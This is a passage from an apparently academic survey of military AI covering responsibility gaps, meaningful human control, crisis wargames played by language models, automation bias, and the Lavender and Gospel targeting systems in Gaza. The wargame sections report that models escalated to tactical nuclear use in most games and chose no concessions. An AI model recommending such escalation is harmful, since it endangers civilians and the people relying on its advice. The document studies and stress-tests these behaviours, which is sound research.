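Matthias stopped at roughly the fourth step and thought society would have to choose between giving up such machines and accepting the responsibility gap. Sparrow added the last two steps. He thought the fifth followed from respect for the enemy and for those killed, whose deaths should matter enough that someone answers for them. He also considered holding the commander responsible, as armies do when artillery misses. But he argued that the more freely a weapon chooses, the less the commander's order explains the result and the less fair it is to blame the commander.

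The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is partly empirical. As Hawley said of Patriot's errors, people can often predict the kind of mistake but not when it will happen. Mistakes of a kind nobody could foresee are much rarer.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control intended to prevent such gaps. It has two conditions, which they adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

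The major with the loitering munition wants to destroy air-defence radars without killing patients, but the enemy has parked a radar in a hospital courtyard. The munition homes in on radar emissions and cannot detect hospitals. It would behave the same way with or without patients nearby, so on its own it does not track her reasons. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole system of people and machines. If her staff check the square for hospitals just before launch, exclude the area around each one and limit the flight to ten minutes, the presence of a hospital changes what the munition attacks. The system then tracks her reasons to the extent that the staff's map is accurate, even though nobody intervenes after launch.

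Tracing depends on what people knew. If the major understood that the munition could not recognise hospitals, and accepted responsibility for where it flew, a death traces back to her. If the manufacturer had told her that it could recognise a red cross on a roof, the death does not trace to her, but it might trace to an engineer who knew the claim was false. If the engineer knew the sensor's limits but not how the army would use it, and the major knew the use but not the limits, no single person understood both, so the tracing condition is not met.

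This account answers part of Hepworth and colleagues' objection. Neither condition requires anyone to steer the weapon or approve each target, so control in this sense is not micro-management. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on also fails the tracing condition, and the ResQu model assigns that operator a zero share of responsibility.

Researchers can test both conditions to some extent. For tracking, they can change a morally relevant fact in a simulation, such as adding a hospital to the map, and see whether the system's behaviour changes. For tracing, they can interview the people involved before an operation and compare their beliefs about the weapon with its test results. Trust plays little part in these conditions, except that a person who trusts a weapon for the wrong reasons will fail the tracing test.

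The account is weaker on thresholds, because neither condition sets how much tracking is enough. A system may respond to hospitals and schools but not to a family sheltering in a barn. It is also unclear whose reasons count when people disagree. A weapon that responded perfectly to a commander who wanted to terrorise a town would track the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can exclude this case because they mean moral reasons, but then someone has to decide which reasons are moral before measuring control.

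### Replies that deny the gap

Several philosophers think that the responsibility gap does not exist or does not matter. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that armed forces already distribute responsibility among everyone who shapes what a soldier does, and can do the same for a machine. In his view, developers are responsible for how the machine behaves and commanders for where they send it. A related reply is that a commander who releases a weapon she cannot predict is to blame for taking that risk, just as a driver is to blame for driving with brakes that sometimes fail, even if the driver could not have known when they would fail.

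These replies cover most realistic cases, because someone usually knew or should have known about the danger. They do not cover a weapon that was thoroughly tested and used in suitable conditions but still killed a civilian. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that such a gap in responsibility can be acceptable. Regulators could set a tolerance, meaning a failure rate low enough to be fair to the people at risk. Engineers build bridges even though one that meets a sound standard may still collapse in a freak storm, and nobody may then deserve blame.

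Sparrow's supporters can answer that storms do not choose whom to kill, whereas a weapon does something that would be a serious wrong if a soldier did it without excuse. The disagreement is therefore about the fifth premise, that every killing in war needs somebody who could deserve blame for it. Ordinary war counts against that premise. A careful soldier who reasonably mistakes a civilian for an attacker may deserve no blame, yet few people conclude that armies should stop using soldiers. But an inquiry can question the soldier to find out whether the mistake was reasonable. An inquiry into a machine's mistake needs records instead, so the cuts to traceability in the September report make the responsibility gap harder to close in practice than in theory.

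States have partly avoided the philosophical problem by assigning accountability in advance. Under the December 2025 draft, states and individuals remain responsible and accountable at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility or accountability to machines. This can work for accountability in Bovens's sense, since a rule can require an officer to appear before a forum and explain a strike, but it cannot make her blameworthy for something she could neither foresee nor control. Punishing her anyway would make her a moral crumple zone. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the clause but told the experts that people can be meaningfully accountable only where they have meaningful control. Criminal law and the law of state responsibility have their own conditions for who must answer, and applying them depends heavily on the facts of a particular strike.

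### AI inside the headquarters

The discussion so far concerns weapons, which have an identifiable moment of launch. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) consider AI that helps commanders understand a situation and plan. They argue that meaningful human control is "no longer an adequate response" because AI will be used in too many command tasks for people to supervise each one, and more oversight of the technology will not prevent its misuse.

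Balis and O'Neill's alternative is trust, which they define as positive expectations about how an AI will behave, without assuming that it has motives. Officers need enough trust in five things, which are the system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and the organisation around it. Balis and O'Neill think the last is the hardest and probably the most important. A headquarters that trains officers to challenge software, and gives them time to do so, may use a mediocre system more safely than a hurried headquarters uses a good one.

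The argument identifies a real weakness in control. If software summarises two hundred intelligence reports and leaves out one that mentions refugees, the commander never sees that choice as a recommendation they could reject. Meaningful control over the eventual strike would have to include control over the summary and over whatever selected the reports. The weapons rules mostly don't cover this. Directive 3000.09 leaves out decision support, and the Geneva definition covers such software only on the broad reading that troubles Sari.

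But the case for replacing control with trust is weaker, because an officer can trust an unreliable summary. Balis and O'Neill ask for an "appropriate level of trust", which has the same flaw as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" unless someone measures how reliable the system is. They also set aside legal and ethical issues, so they do not say who would answer for the missing report. Tracing would still apply, since an investigator could ask whether anyone in the headquarters knew how the software selected what to leave out. Their paper draws on literature and on interviews from 2021 and 2022, before language models entered general use, and builds on earlier work by QinetiQ, a company that sells technology to armed forces. The number of tasks has grown since then, which supports their premise more than their proposal to replace control with trust.

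### When the supplier sets limits

The parties to these rules are states, commanders and operators, but in February 2026 a company also sought a role. The US defence department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, to accept contract terms that allowed any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current models were not reliable enough to power such weapons. Officials answered that the law already restricts what the armed forces may do, and that a contractor should not decide how they operate. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

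Principal-agent theory gives both the developer and the department an argument. The developer usually knows more than the buyer about where its model fails, so its refusal provides information that a commander needs but does not have. But the defence secretary, unlike Anthropic's executives, has to answer to Congress. The department can waive Directive 3000.09 by itself, but not a limit in a supplier's contract. It can still buy from another supplier, so the contractual limit holds only while the alternatives are worse or their developers insist on the same terms.

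## Crisis wargames with language models: strategy and escalation

Whether governments go to war depends on what each expects the other to do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control any use of nuclear weapons. Language models may still shape the advice those people receive. Researchers can't study such decisions by observing nuclear wars, so they use wargames, in which people or models play governments in an imagined crisis.

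### Automated threats

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists often model a nuclear crisis as chicken, a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the invented example below, two governments, A and B, each choose to yield or stand firm. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
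|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A stands firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A thinks B will stand firm with probability q. Standing firm gives A an average payoff of (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q, and yielding gives −q. A should therefore stand firm only if q is below 10%. If neither side can commit in advance and both behave alike, each stands firm 10% of the time in equilibrium. War then breaks out in 1% of crises, and each side's average payoff is −0.1.

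B would do better if A were sure that B would stand firm. But a promise to stand firm is not credible, because B would rather lose 1 than 10. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that B can gain by giving up its ability to yield, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Suppose B builds a system that retaliates automatically and shows it to A. A would now certainly lose 10 by standing firm, so A yields and B gets 1. Building the system also signals resolve, since a government that was only bluffing would be unlikely to take the risk.

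However, the system might fire on a false alarm after A has yielded. If the probability of this in one crisis is f, B's average payoff is 1 − 11f, which is higher than −0.1 whenever f is below 10%. The probability of war changes from 1% to f. If f is 5%, B still gains from automating, although war becomes five times as likely. If both governments automate, neither can yield, so they go to war.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. A machine that retaliated on such a warning would have started a war. The Soviet Union also built a partly automated system called Perimeter. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), Perimeter checked for signs of a nuclear explosion and, if it had lost contact with the leadership, passed launch authority to a junior official in a bunker.

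Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument on British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, and the experiment randomly varied Russia's threats against countries that helped Estonia. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than ambiguous ones. All three samples gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, while the members of parliament did not. Politicians who share the members' view would notice the commitment and overlook the risk of accidental use.

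In game theory, trust is a belief about what the other side will do, and delegating to a machine is valuable because it removes a choice. The theory leaves out accountability because it treats each government as a single player.

### Losses and advisers

Game theory takes payoffs as given, while prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people value them. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses weigh more than equal gains, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimates, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25x^0.88.

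Suppose a president must either give up one province or fight, which will cost two provinces or none. Losing one is worth −2.25 and losing two is worth −4.14. At even odds, fighting averages −2.07, so the president fights, and would still fight if the chance of losing both were anything below 54%. This calculation leaves out the theory's account of how people distort probabilities. The theory therefore predicts that leaders will take their greatest risks when they think they are losing.

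Leaders also rarely decide alone. In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for the tendency of close-knit advisory groups to suppress doubts to preserve agreement. The political scientist Alexander George recommended having advisers with comparable resources argue for different options. A language model could help by raising a neglected objection. It could also give five advisers the same answer, and their agreement could then be mistaken for independent confirmation, as the repeated reports were on the *Vincennes*. Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

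### Models playing alone

Testing that warning requires human decision-makers, but in most published experiments models play every government, with no human players. In other experiments models imitate particular people, and in a few people make the decisions with a model's advice. Reports often treat all of these as evidence about "AI in war", although only the last kind measures how people and AI interact.

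Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran the best-known early games in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how eight model-run countries chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five of the tested models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 newer models in 2025.

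In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both sides forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one and notified only the player whose choice had changed.

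At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was the final action three times, twice because of the accident rule. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear threats and strikes, and no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline.

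Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. Half of the scenarios were about escalation. In those, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, though nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%.

The two results differ partly because Payne measured nuclear use per game, while Jensen and colleagues measured it per answer. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it, which is only half the share Payne found. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference either, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Payne's games themselves probably encouraged nuclear use.

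### What the games can show

The instructions given to the models are one likely cause of escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. When the models playing the countries set their own goals, they avoided war, and they did so again when one side received tactical nuclear weapons. When that side instead had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that objectives cause escalation more than any tendency in the models, but concede that a few runs of each version cannot settle the question. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame training text full of writing about coercion and deterrence.

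Some of Payne's evidence partly repeats what he told the models. He reports that models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in every game between a rising and a declining power, and counts this as support for a theory of such rivalries. But the models had read in the scenario that "this opportunity may not come again". Similarly, he attributes a "madman" strategy to Gemini, but the game described one leader as unpredictable.

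Models can answer identical prompts differently. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, so it does not prove bias.

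The games also lack real stakes. Players in Payne's games could win with a nuclear strike, and two games ended that way on the last possible turn. GPT-5.2's escalation near deadlines looks like the risk-taking that prospect theory predicts for someone who is losing. But under these rules, a player about to lose anyway has nothing to lose by escalating, so ordinary payoff calculations predict the same behaviour. Describing identical payoffs once as gains and once as losses would help distinguish between these two explanations.

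Finally, 21 games is a small sample, no matter how much text the models wrote. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's twelve results would still split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. The three games between copies of the same model also do not support Payne's conclusion that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict. Payne bases it on two copies of Claude that believed each other's threats and finished their game in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 with equally high credibility played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, and the least credible pair, two copies of Gemini, crossed the nuclear threshold first.

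### Models imitating people

A model that stands in for a person needs to reproduce that person's choices. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues put 107 national security experts (214 in a later version) through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams of these experts. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with changes to the scenario. Giving the simulated players extreme traits, such as pacifism, made no significant difference.

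This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace human players, since advisory groups are useful partly because their members have different views and disagree. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether they do, because it has no human answers for comparison.

### People deciding with a model's advice

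The closest experimental test of a nuclear warning, modelled on Petrov's situation, comes from an undergraduate thesis. In a survey, 113 people worked through five crises between the United States and North Korea and had one minute and 45 seconds for each. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

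In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly safe, but the AI gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike.

| Group | Launched a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI with no earlier failure | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

The percentages fit 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two rows therefore runs from about 4 to 41 percentage points. There is reasonable evidence of an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

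The assessment drew only on the 25 indicators, so it added no new evidence, and the thesis attributes the extra launches to automation bias. But a participant with so little time might reasonably have thought that software had read the indicators more carefully. No group received the same warning from a human adviser, so participants might have deferred to any adviser with a good record. Seeing the AI fail seems to have made them more careful, which suggests an inexpensive form of training. But the final crisis tested only an unsupported warning, so they might also have ignored a correct one.

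Most participants had no relevant expertise, and their answers had no consequences. They tended to launch when they thought the chance of attack was above about 61%. Under the threshold rule from the *Vincennes* case, a person with that threshold treats an unprovoked nuclear strike as only about one and a half times as bad as failing to pre-empt a real attack. A president might set the threshold much higher.

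Advice can lose its influence when the stakes are real. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, another person or nobody, and neither ChatGPT's advice nor a person's changed how they split the money. Sharing a prize is very different from reading a missile warning, but the result is a reason to distrust effects of advice measured in experiments where the consequences are imaginary.

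Other games include human players but don't test how advice affects their decisions. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) had NATO defence attachés play against an AI-run opponent and judge whether it behaved like Russia. In early 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* had experienced players face a rival whose use of AI was uncertain. A direct test of advice would randomly assign experienced officials an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser, and would include both right and wrong advice.

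### The case for AI wargames

Defenders of AI wargames can point out that human games have similar faults. League and Dawson note that researchers can rarely run enough human games for statistical analysis, that players' backgrounds and moods vary, and that games reward action more than real life does. Models can play thousands of games while researchers change one condition. Payne accepts that games played by models are useful only once researchers have checked where models do and don't reason like people.

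RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* provides some of that checking. It reports that AI-run games agreed with human tabletop exercises that nuclear use is most plausible when a threat is critical but does not endanger a state's existence. This agreement is encouraging, but both kinds of game may draw on the same strategic literature, and neither is a record of real wars. RUSI also found that decisive victories were rare, whereas all of Payne's games had a winner, which suggests that a game's rules strongly affect its outcome.

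Wargames can still be useful without predicting anything. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in nuclear war and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that armed forces should use open-ended games to stress-test the models, and should not base plans or doctrine on them without an auditable safety case. The evidence best supports using games to stress-test models, because a single game in which a model recommends a nuclear strike shows that it can do so, even if nobody knows how often it would.

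### Inside government

A government that adopts such a model has to fit it into its existing procedures. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) study the people who do this for decisions to go to war. These integrators tell developers what ministers and generals need, and teach those leaders what the model's output means. Müller and colleagues argue that after a failure people usually blame the design or the user and overlook the integrators.

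Their historical example is Japanese naval codes in 1942, when repeated use of one codeword for a location helped American codebreakers work out that Japan planned to attack Midway. The weakness was in how people used the code, and better integration could have corrected it.

Advice about war is harder to correct than a compromised naval code. A navy can discover that an enemy has read its messages, but nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had not attacked. Calibration therefore has little meaning for the advice as a whole, though researchers can still score parts of it, such as a forecast that troops will cross a border by Friday. If a parliament later questions ministers about a war, it will also need records of what the integrators told those ministers about the system's limits.

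Governments also differ in how much risk they will accept from AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that this depends mainly on how confident they are that enough of their nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate with a second strike. A confident government can take time to check a warning, so it has less reason to automate than one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first hour. Horowitz suggests that this may explain why American officials have been cautious while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers, and that North Korea and Pakistan may also be tempted to automate.

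AI could strengthen or weaken that confidence. Software that tracks submarines and mobile launchers would weaken it, though Horowitz doubts that such tracking will be easy. Faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz also expects that as the technology matures, people will first trust it too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves, so whether a given system is dangerous or useful could depend on the decade in which it is used.

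Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test the argument yet. A government with secure forces that automated its launch decisions would count against it. Researchers would have to measure a government's confidence in its forces independently, since inferring it from a decision to automate would make the argument true by definition. They would also have to separate the effect of confidence from that of regime type, because Horowitz thinks autocrats may prefer machines to soldiers who might turn on them. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations by studying Russia and North Korea. Britain, a democracy whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, would be a better test if those submarines became easier to find.

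## Target recommendation in Gaza: people, software and procedure as one system

Most of the experiments described so far gave one person one recommendation. In the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, hundreds of Israeli soldiers used several programs, databases and standing orders to choose which people and buildings in Gaza to bomb. Two of the programs are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous soldiers, and the Israeli army disputes much of it.

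### The competing accounts

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain that the software starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them. Officers chose a cutoff, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 names. About two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names and judged 90% of them correct, the army let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, to confirm that the target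 was a man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, that the army does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that analysts must examine every target independently. Two longer investigations followed in December 2024. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

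| | +972 Magazine | IDF | The Washington Post | Kingsley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people | A database | Software that scores people | A database of suspects' phone numbers and addresses |
| Check on each name | About 20 seconds | Independent examination by an analyst | Three minutes to five hours, but at times only that the target was male | Varied by unit, and in some a listing was enough |
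| Civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | 15 or 20 | No fixed number | About 15 | Up to 20, halved from November 2023 |

In their paper on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues call reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect" and attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But the Post, which they cite, also reports checks that only confirmed the target was male, and a soldier told it that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Some units probably hardly checked targets in the early weeks, while others worked carefully. The army told the Times that relying on Lavender alone was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. If that is true, the shortest checks violated policy.

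Sources also disagree about what the software is. Kingsley's description is close to the army's, but +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold for attack. He may have meant a different system. A database with a scoring program attached would fit every account except the army's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist.

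It is also unclear how many strikes came from the list. One of +972's sources said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, which is about when others say the army approved the list for use without checks. If both accounts are right, few of those strikes relied on an unchecked list. Legal assessments also differ. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of armed conflict. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), US officials told Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, that Israel had not broken that law.

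### Studying the whole system

Several frameworks treat people, software and procedure as a single unit of analysis. Studying only the person who spent 20 seconds reviewing a name would reveal little about how the name reached the screen or what happened to it afterwards.

The oldest framework is sociotechnical systems theory. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London described what happened when British coal mines mechanised. Managers replaced small teams that did the whole job with large shifts that each did one task, and both output and morale suffered. Tavistock researchers later found pits where teams shared all the tasks and got better results from the same machinery. They concluded that organisations should design work and technology together.

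A researcher using this theory lists the points where an error can enter and asks who could notice and correct it. According to +972, one common error in Gaza arose when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother. An analyst looking for corroboration might have noticed, but the Post reports that at the start of the war the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. The theory predicts that units with the same software but different procedures will have different error rates, so equal rates would count against it. Kingsley found suitable units to compare. Some officers confirmed a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role, while others accepted a listing.

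Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, developed the theory of distributed cognition by watching a navigation team on a US Navy ship. He described the team's work in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down and another drew the lines on a chart. No single person worked out the ship's position, so Hutchins treated the team and its instruments as one thinking system. He followed each piece of information as it changed form and passed from person to person.

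The Israeli system turns phone records into a score, the score into a listing, and the listing into a line in a report. Two people who score 75 and 99 look identical once both have cleared the cutoff. The Post reports that senior commanders could not see whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports knew. Aboard the *Vincennes*, the label "F-14" was separated from its source in much the same way. A researcher would also measure how long the handovers take. Kingsley describes a November 2023 strike carried out seven hours after officers had last checked the target's location. The target had left, and the strike killed two women.

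Hutchins's approach explains how information degrades better than it explains why staff worked so quickly. To explain the pace, a researcher needs to observe the quotas and how staff talked. Five officers told the Times that their units encouraged many staff to propose a certain number of targets each day. One source in +972 Magazine's 2023 report on the Gospel, *'A mass assassination factory'*, said that staff felt they were judged by how many targets they generated.

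Actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s, goes further and describes people and things in the same terms. Its basic unit is the actant, anyone or anything that takes part in a process. In one of Latour's examples, asking hotel guests to leave their keys at the desk does not work well, so the manager attaches a heavy weight to each key, and most guests hand it in. The researcher asks what would change without each actant.

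Three of +972's sources said that the army in Gaza used only unguided bombs on Lavender's junior targets, to save the expensive ones. One said the army would not strike a junior militant in a high-rise, because that required an expensive bomb that destroys a single floor. The stock of munitions thus helped determine which families were in danger. A study of only the operator and the screen would miss this. However, a researcher can keep adding actants without limit, and no observation would show that the theory was wrong. By the standard used for the other frameworks, the theory is more a method of description than a framework.

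In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) borrows the idea of the actant but focuses on practices, the things people routinely do with machines. Bode defines agency as the ability to make choices and act, and argues that it arises in the interaction between people and technology. Practices range from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more for machine agency. Bode criticises armed forces for dividing work by what humans and machines are each "best at", because working with a machine changes what the person does. In earlier work, Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that practices also create norms, so what soldiers do every day can come to count as acceptable human involvement, regardless of what diplomats agree in Geneva.

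A researcher using Bode's spectrum would follow one practice over time. According to +972, officers first used Lavender as an aid, then checked that it had not made a mistake, and finally checked only that the target was male. A person approved each target throughout, but the practice moved a long way towards the machine end of the spectrum. Bode gives no way to measure position, so two researchers could place the same practice differently. Recording how long officers spend on each name and how often they reject one would make the placement less arbitrary.

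In this case, people mostly trusted a procedure. One senior officer told +972 that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. Others said the army asked them to treat the software's output as an order, so they may have relied on it without trusting it.

### How long a real check would take

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 wrong names reached the reviewers. The 10% comes from a sample, so it is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. +972 also reports that Israel estimated Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. If Lavender was meant to mark only Hamas members, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 names, or 19%, would be wrong even if it found every member. Members of Islamic Jihad could explain the difference, but only if the list included most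 of both groups. A looser definition of "Hamas operative" could also explain it, and one of +972's sources said the army sometimes used one.

The Post reports that the target centre has a staff of about 300 and operates around the clock. If they worked 12-hour shifts and only reviewed Lavender's list, about 150 people would be reviewing it at any time.

| Time per name | Staff hours for 37,000 names | Time for 150 people on duty |
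|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1.4 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 10 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 51 days |

The 20-second check would remove a wrong name only when the voice on the phone was a woman's. If a one-hour check caught 80% of the wrong names, it would remove 2,960 of them and take 12.5 staff hours for each one removed.

Another of +972's sources defended the short checks by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". That is true of the whole list, but the army could have checked only the names it was about to strike. It reported attacking 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Checking each one for an hour would have taken 12% of the centre's 3,600 daily staff hours, and checking each for five hours would have taken 60%. The staff had other work and Arabic speakers may have been scarce, but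 the length of the check still seems to have been largely a choice.

### Changing the threshold

Suppose that an officer raises Lavender's cutoff, removing the 10,000 lowest-scoring names from the list, and that a quarter of those names had been listed by mistake.

| | Higher cutoff | Lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 27,000 | 37,000 |
| Militants | 25,800 | 33,300 |
| Wrong names | 1,200 (4%) | 3,700 (10%) |

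Lowering the cutoff again makes the list 37% longer and triples the number of wrong names. The software gives everyone the same score as before, and the reviewer spends the same 20 seconds looking for the same thing. An experiment on the reviewer's automation bias would find no difference between the two cutoffs. A senior officer told +972 that the army did attack at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and at times the list filled with police and civil defence workers.

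A second threshold limits how many civilians a strike may endanger. The army often lacked time to count the people in a house. Kingsley reports that the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each, and usually assumed that the same share remained in every building. If a building had 25 residents before the war and 40% of the sector's residents seem to have stayed, this method gives an estimate of 10 people. An officer may then approve the strike under a limit of 20 but not under a limit of five. If relatives from another district have moved in, the true number could be 30, but the estimate would still be 10.

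The timing supports the view that commanders' choices mattered most. The order allowing officers to endanger up to 20 civilians went out at 1 p.m. on 7 October, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's list. But an order to attack tens of thousands of junior militants would have had much less effect if staff had still had to find them by hand. A former chief of staff said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the army's AI target system produced 100 a day once it was activated in 2021. The limits on civilian deaths and the software each made the other more deadly, so it is probably a mistake to ask which of them caused the deaths.

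### If everyone contributed, who answers?

Critics object that if agency is spread over reviewers, programmers, phones and bombs, no one is accountable. The reviewer can blame the list, the programmer can point out that officers chose the cutoff, and the commander can say that analysts had orders to verify each name.

A defender can reply that describing how an outcome came about does not divide up the duty to explain it. Blame is not a fixed quantity, so holding a general to account for the limit of 20 does not excuse an officer who skipped a check. Tracing the whole chain also produces a longer list of people to question, including whoever decided that a sample of several hundred names was enough. According to a source who worked with the team responsible, someone also put civil defence workers into the training data. One officer told +972 that, on his own initiative, he had added about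 1,200 people to the system that tracked when targets were at home. In Bovens's terms, each is an actor whom a forum could question. An inquiry that asked only who approved the strike would find the reviewer who spent 20 seconds on it and had the least influence. By +972's account, the army knew the error rate in advance and could have lowered it, so this is not a responsibility gap either.

The reply fits Bode's account, in which the machine's part results from its designers' choices. It is harder to reconcile with actor-network theory, because a researcher who describes a general and a phone in the same terms needs a reason from outside the theory to question only the general.

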